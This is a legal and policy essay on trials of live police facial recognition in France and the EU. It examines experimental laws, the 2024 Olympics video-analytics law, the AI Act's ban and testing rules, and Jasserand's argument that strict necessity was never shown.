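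In May 2021 a bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, proposed a scientific experiment with four uses, including facial recognition in place of tickets. The bill would have let a supervisory committee of researchers and civil society add more uses, weakening the limited scope that is one of the main safeguards of an experimental law. A 2022 report by the Sénat, the upper house, recommended a three-year limit and an independent committee of scientists and ethics specialists, whose evaluations would be public. In June 2023 the Sénat passed a bill for a three-year experiment, but it stalled in the lower house.

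One strong argument for such a law is that parliament should decide whether to hold a trial, and set its limits, if only a trial in real conditions can show whether facial recognition helps police find wanted people. In Britain, the police largely set those limits themselves. Putting a time limit on the law also forces parliament to reconsider the question. A later Assemblée nationale report found that French trials had been too limited to support firm conclusions, though it also called legislation urgent.

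The main objection is that a trial can make permanent use seem settled before anyone has evaluated it. Nice is a good example. In the same 2019 report, the city asked for a law within months so that police would be familiar with a mature technology by the 2024 Olympics. In one of the attached police reports, the police looked forward to facial recognition on all the city's cameras and suggested adding software that detects emotions. Someone in the Assemblée nationale later argued that the carnival had convinced the sceptics, although the CNIL had found the evidence incomplete.

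The LED's strict necessity requirement is also hard to meet, because an experiment is meant to find out whether the technology is useful at all. Supporters can reply that the trial itself is necessary if volunteers and recorded footage cannot provide the answer. This argument is reasonable for a short, narrow trial but much less convincing for a three-year programme that scans whole crowds.

### Algorithms for the Olympics, without faces

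According to CORDIS, Jasserand's project found that French institutions had "pushed relentlessly, but without success" for an experimental law on facial recognition. They instead obtained algorithmic video surveillance for the 2024 Olympics.

Vie publique's *Sécurité des JO 2024 de Paris* (2023) explains that, under the bill, algorithms would analyse footage from CCTV cameras and drones and flag, in real time, predetermined events that might threaten people's safety. Such software can look for an event, such as a sudden crowd movement, without recognising anyone. The law, passed in May 2023, did not permit facial recognition, and France's digital ethics committee, CNPEN (2024), noted that facial recognition was absent from the Games. Nice also joined this experiment, and told the Tribunal administratif de Nice that it had bought new software for it.

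The law had the main features of experimental legislation. It listed what authorities could do, set the experiment to end in March 2025 and created an evaluation committee. Martin, Panot and colleagues (2025) described the evaluation as lukewarm in *Proposition de loi visant à l'interdiction de la reconnaissance faciale*, a bill to ban facial recognition. They oppose the technology, so their description is not neutral. They also argued that such experiments make surveillance seem normal, and pointed out that parliament had just voted to extend this one to 2027.

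The Constitutional Council struck down the extension later that month because it had too little to do with the transport security bill that contained it. The government then included another extension in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The time limit made parliament vote again, as supporters of experimental laws say it should. But lawmakers voted for the first extension despite a lukewarm evaluation, and it failed on a procedural point.

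In January 2026 the Conseil d'État rejected Nice's request to annul a CNIL opinion on another of the city's projects. Nice had been using algorithms on cameras at school entrances to detect illegally parked cars and alert the city police, and the CNIL had said in May 2025 that the law did not permit this. French law allows CCTV in public places but does not mention software that continuously analyses the images, and the court did not accept that this omission amounted to permission. By the same reasoning, a French city certainly needs specific legal authority to search a crowd for a face.

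## The AI Act's rules on testing and Jasserand's necessity argument

A French law allowing live facial recognition would have to comply with the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act treats facial recognition as a form of remote biometric identification (RBI), which covers systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The Act does not replace the LED, as Jasserand points out in her slides, so a police trial in the EU has to comply with both.

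### The ban and its exceptions

Article 5 prohibits the police, and anyone acting for them, from using RBI in real time in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. As Jasserand's 2025 chapter explains, a space is publicly accessible if an undetermined number of people can enter it, even if it is privately owned or they have to buy a ticket. A member state may pass a law that permits live use for any of three purposes:

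- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying suspects or perpetrators of serious crimes that are listed in Annex II and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even with such a law, the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They must also persuade a court or an independent administrative authority that the particular use is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency they can start without permission, but must ask for it within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.

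The Cardiff watchlist, which in effect covered every suspect in the force's area, would not meet these conditions. Annex II includes murder, terrorism and armed robbery, but not shoplifting.

The ban also does not cover many uses of facial recognition. Private guards in a shopping centre may still scan faces for their own security if data protection law allows it, and the police may search recorded footage under lighter rules. In her slides, Jasserand cites Hungary, which changed its law in 2025 so that police could use facial recognition to identify people at banned events such as Pride. Attending one is not an Annex II crime, so identifying people live would break the ban, but searching the footage later might not. Jasserand objects that the Act never explains why a delayed search is less dangerous.

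### When a trial counts as use

According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, Article 5 bans only the use of live RBI, so companies may develop and sell such systems. The Act does not define "use", and whether the police may try the systems out on the public depends on how several provisions interact.

The Act exempts tests done before a system goes on the market, but not tests in the real world, according to the Commission's guidelines as reported in Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). Article 60 governs real-world tests of high-risk systems "without prejudice to the prohibitions under Article 5". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote parts of Article 60 in July 2026 but kept that condition. Annex III lists remote biometric identification (RBI) as high-risk only where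 the law permits its use.

A developer could still argue that testing a prototype is not "use". Under Article 3(57), a real-world test that meets all the Act's conditions does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service, and the Commission's guidelines describe use as happening after one of those steps. But if real-world tests could never be use, Article 60's reference to Article 5 would have almost no effect.

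The argument would rarely help the police anyway. Article 60 covers tests by a system's developer before the system goes on the market, whereas the British forces tested commercial software. A force in the EU that did the same would be using the product, and calling the deployment a trial would not exempt it from the ban. An operational trial is therefore unlawful unless it falls under one of the three exceptions and meets all their conditions.

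The ban does not apply to a trial at a site that only volunteers can enter, because such a site is not publicly accessible. A volunteer trial on an open street falls under the ban only if it is "for the purposes of law enforcement", which the Act defines in the same words as the LED. If a test has that purpose only when officers may act on its alerts, a test that only measures errors falls outside the ban, though a court could take a stricter view.

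### Testing plans and consent

For real-world tests that Article 5 does not ban, Article 60 requires the developer to submit a plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act. For police biometrics, that authority is the data protection authority or a body that meets the same standards of independence. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. A test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more.

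Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent after learning about the test's aims, its duration and their right to withdraw. Article 60 makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the participants, and the organisers must delete the participants' data afterwards.

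This exception cannot cover an operational trial, because being stopped or arrested is a negative effect. It could cover a test in which the system scans a crowd and nobody acts on the alerts. But if the watchlist contained people wanted by the police, officers would have to ignore an alert even for a murder suspect, so it makes more sense to use a watchlist of volunteers.

The exception also does not provide a legal basis under the LED. The European Union's 2026 amendments confirm that the Act leaves the directive's rules intact, apart from two provisions on reusing data and correcting bias.

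### What a sandbox can offer

Regulatory sandboxes are the third tool in Jasserand's 2023 chapter. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, the developer and the supervising authority agree on a plan beforehand. If the system processes personal data, the data protection authority must be involved. This is an advantage over a DPIA, which the police write themselves.

But the supervising authority cannot waive Article 5 or supply the law that the LED requires. Developers who follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are protected from fines, but this protection does not authorise them to scan people in the street. Article 59 lets them reuse personal data collected for other purposes, such as custody photographs, to develop certain systems in the public interest, but it does not let them collect new facial images. For law enforcement, this reuse needs a specific law, and the work must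 not lead to decisions about the people in the data.

Sandboxes also exist partly to help companies bring products to market sooner, and the authority's final report becomes public only if both the authority and the developer agree. A sandbox would suit a test of whether software makes more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities, which South Wales Police never checked. It is poorly suited to deciding whether a city should accept live facial recognition at all.

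Many of the rules are not yet in force. The 2026 amendments delayed the sandboxes by a year and most duties for high-risk systems by 16 months:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on live RBI for law enforcement, with its exceptions | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| Real-world testing under Articles 60 and 61 | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| At least one national sandbox in operation | Due by 2 August 2027 |
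| High-risk duties for RBI, including retrospective police searches | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Article 5 already requires police to assess the effect on fundamental rights before any live use, but because of the delay, Article 27, which sets out how to make that assessment, does not apply until December 2027. The amended Article 27 will let police reuse parts of their DPIA. If the DPIA rests on a legal mistake, as it did in *Bridges*, the new assessment may repeat it.

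### What a testing plan should contain

Article 60 leaves the detailed contents of a testing plan to the Commission. Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li, the legal scholars behind the University of Birmingham study that found police trials lacking in oversight, proposed in 2025 that real-world tests of AI should be responsible in three ways:

- **Epistemically:** The test can produce reliable knowledge, because the organisers fix its purpose, methods and criteria for success beforehand.
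- **Ethically:** The organisers protect everyone the test affects, and normally obtain informed consent from those who take part.
- **Legally:** They identify the rights and duties at stake before the test begins, including duties not to discriminate, and comply with them.

Yeung and Li also distinguish between whether the software matches faces correctly and whether it helps the police do something useful, which police trials tend to mix up. In the British trials, many officers stood ready to respond to alerts, so the arrests are weak evidence of what would happen on an ordinary shift. The London watchlists also changed in size, which made the trials hard to compare.

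The Act already requires a plan to describe the test's objectives and methodology. The main addition would be a standard that the system can fail. Suppose the plan required fewer than one false alert per 10,000 faces. Software with exactly that error rate would have about a 5% chance of scanning 30,000 faces without a false alert. To be 95% confident that the software met the standard, the organisers would need to scan about 30,000 faces with no false alerts, compared with the roughly 18,000 scanned in all ten operational trials in London combined.

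A plan to test usefulness also needs a comparison. The police could send the same number of officers to the same streets on similar days, with photographs but no facial recognition, and count how many wanted people they find. Without such a comparison, even a trial with many arrests cannot show that a less intrusive method would have done worse.

### Necessity before proportionality

Jasserand criticises the AI Act because its drafters never made a comparison of this kind. In *The Future AI Act and Facial Recognition Technologies in Public Spaces* (2023), she examined the draft while the EU institutions were still negotiating it, and asked whether the proposed rules passed the legal test of necessity. The Commission and the Council wanted to ban live use, with three exceptions. Parliament wanted to ban all uses by everyone, except retrospective police searches for specific serious crimes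 with a judge's permission. Jasserand develops the argument and applies it to the final text in her chapter in the book edited by Menéndez González and Mobilio.

The necessity argument begins with the order of the tests: necessity comes before the weighing of gains against harms. Testing necessity requires facts about the alternatives, and a court that skips this test may approve an unnecessary intrusion.

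Jasserand finds that courts often replace this test with an examination of safeguards. Safeguards can make an intrusion less harmful, but they don't show that it was needed. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep data about everyone's communications. Advocate General Cruz Villalón, who advised the court on the case, had suggested comparing the directive with a "quick freeze", in which companies preserve particular data only once the authorities ask. The judges did not discuss that alternative and looked at whether the directive had enough safeguards. They relied on safeguards again in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016).

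Jasserand finds a better method in a 2017 toolkit from the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The toolkit's four steps are to describe the measure, identify the rights it affects, define its objective, and choose the least intrusive option that works. Before considering safeguards, lawmakers must provide "sufficient and scientifically verifiable evidence" of the problem and show that existing or less intrusive measures cannot deal with it.

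Jasserand accepts that the three exceptions in Article 5 pursue legitimate aims. But Recital 33 of the Act merely asserts that live RBI is strictly necessary in those situations and that their importance outweighs the risks. The Commission's impact assessment relied on several governments' responses to a public consultation, including those of France and Denmark. Jasserand finds no discussion of alternatives in the assessment, the proposal or the Act, and concludes that the exceptions seem to have been primarily a political decision.

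This shows only that the EU never demonstrated that live facial recognition is necessary, not that it is unnecessary. The evidence may not have existed. Tracol (2025), in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, writes that the technology's benefits for law enforcement still lack clear quantifiable evidence.

### What *Glukhin* left open

Jasserand sees a similar problem in the Strasbourg court's judgment in *Glukhin v Russia*. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of another protester. The police identified him from images posted online and arrested him a week later on the underground, apparently with the help of live facial recognition. A court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration.

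The Strasbourg court considers an interference with private life necessary only if it answers a "pressing social need". It found no such need in this case because the technology was highly intrusive, the police had used it in real time and the offence was minor. Jasserand thinks this conclusion was logical. But the judges reached it by weighing those factors against each other, which is a test of proportionality, so they left open which police uses would pass.

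She also questions whether it was the court's role to settle such a political issue when European states disagree about it. That is a fair point, but it makes her own position harder to defend. If judges should not settle the issue and EU legislators did not, national lawmakers and the bodies that authorise each use have to.

### Can national authorities fill the gap?

A good reply to part of Jasserand's criticism is that the AI Act lets member states make exceptions to a ban, but requires them to show that each exception is necessary. The Act itself does not authorise anyone to scan a street. A judge considering a particular request may also know things that the EU's legislators could not, such as that a child disappeared near a certain station an hour ago and that ordinary CCTV has lost track of her. Jasserand accepts that national laws might provide the missing justification.

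But the judge cannot find out that afternoon whether live facial recognition helps find missing children. Unless someone has already studied this, the judge can check only that the request concerns a real emergency and a permitted purpose, and has to take the police's word that the camera will help.

A 2022 Conseil d'État ruling on retrospective searches of the French criminal records database shows how undemanding such a review can be. The database held about six million images of suspects and victims in 2019, according to Jasserand's slides. The court found the searches "absolutely necessary" because officers could not compare so many images by hand. In her chapter, Jasserand considers this far from the Supervisor's understanding of strict necessity.

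The court did at least consider an alternative, but one that was bound to fail. By its reasoning, the more photographs the police store, the more necessary the software becomes. Applied to live facial recognition, the same reasoning would favour long watchlists, since no officer can memorise 900 faces. The ruling is also a weak precedent for live use because it concerned retrospective searches, which start with an image connected to an investigation, while a live system scans everyone who walks past.

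Gikay's proposal to regulate live facial recognition gradually has an advantage over Jasserand's approach, because limited use would produce some of the evidence that her test requires. But the LED requires strict necessity from the first deployment. Article 5 also prohibits the obvious first step, an operational deployment to find people wanted for all kinds of offences. In the EU, a gradual approach would therefore have to begin with tests that do not intrude on the public.

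### The problem of evidence

The necessity test looks circular when applied to trials. Before scanning the public, the police must show that less intrusive methods would not work as well, but they seem to need results from scanning the public to show this.

Volunteer trials partly resolve the circularity. With enough volunteers on a closed site, organisers can measure missed matches and false alerts and rehearse the police response. For these purposes, the police have no good reason to scan people who have not agreed.

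Suppose such a trial shows that the software finds 80% of the people on its watchlist and makes one false alert per 10,000 faces. On a street with 10,000 passers-by, five of whom are on the watchlist, it would find four of them and make about one false alert. If none of the passers-by were on the watchlist, it would still make about one false alert. The volunteer trial cannot show which of these streets the police are dealing with, or whether officers would have found the four people without the software.

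Under the LED, supporters can still argue that a short operational trial is necessary to learn these remaining facts. That argument does not work under the AI Act, because learning such facts is not one of the three purposes for which Article 5 permits live use.

European police therefore have to look elsewhere for evidence. Their own records can show how officers found wanted people in the past and how long it took. British results help somewhat, though the watchlists and police practices differ. The other source is live use authorised by a court under one of the exceptions. The police must notify the authorities of each use, and the Commission publishes annual reports. If the notifications also recorded which other methods the police had tried, and whether the camera or something else found the person, they would gradually provide the comparison that Jasserand could not find.
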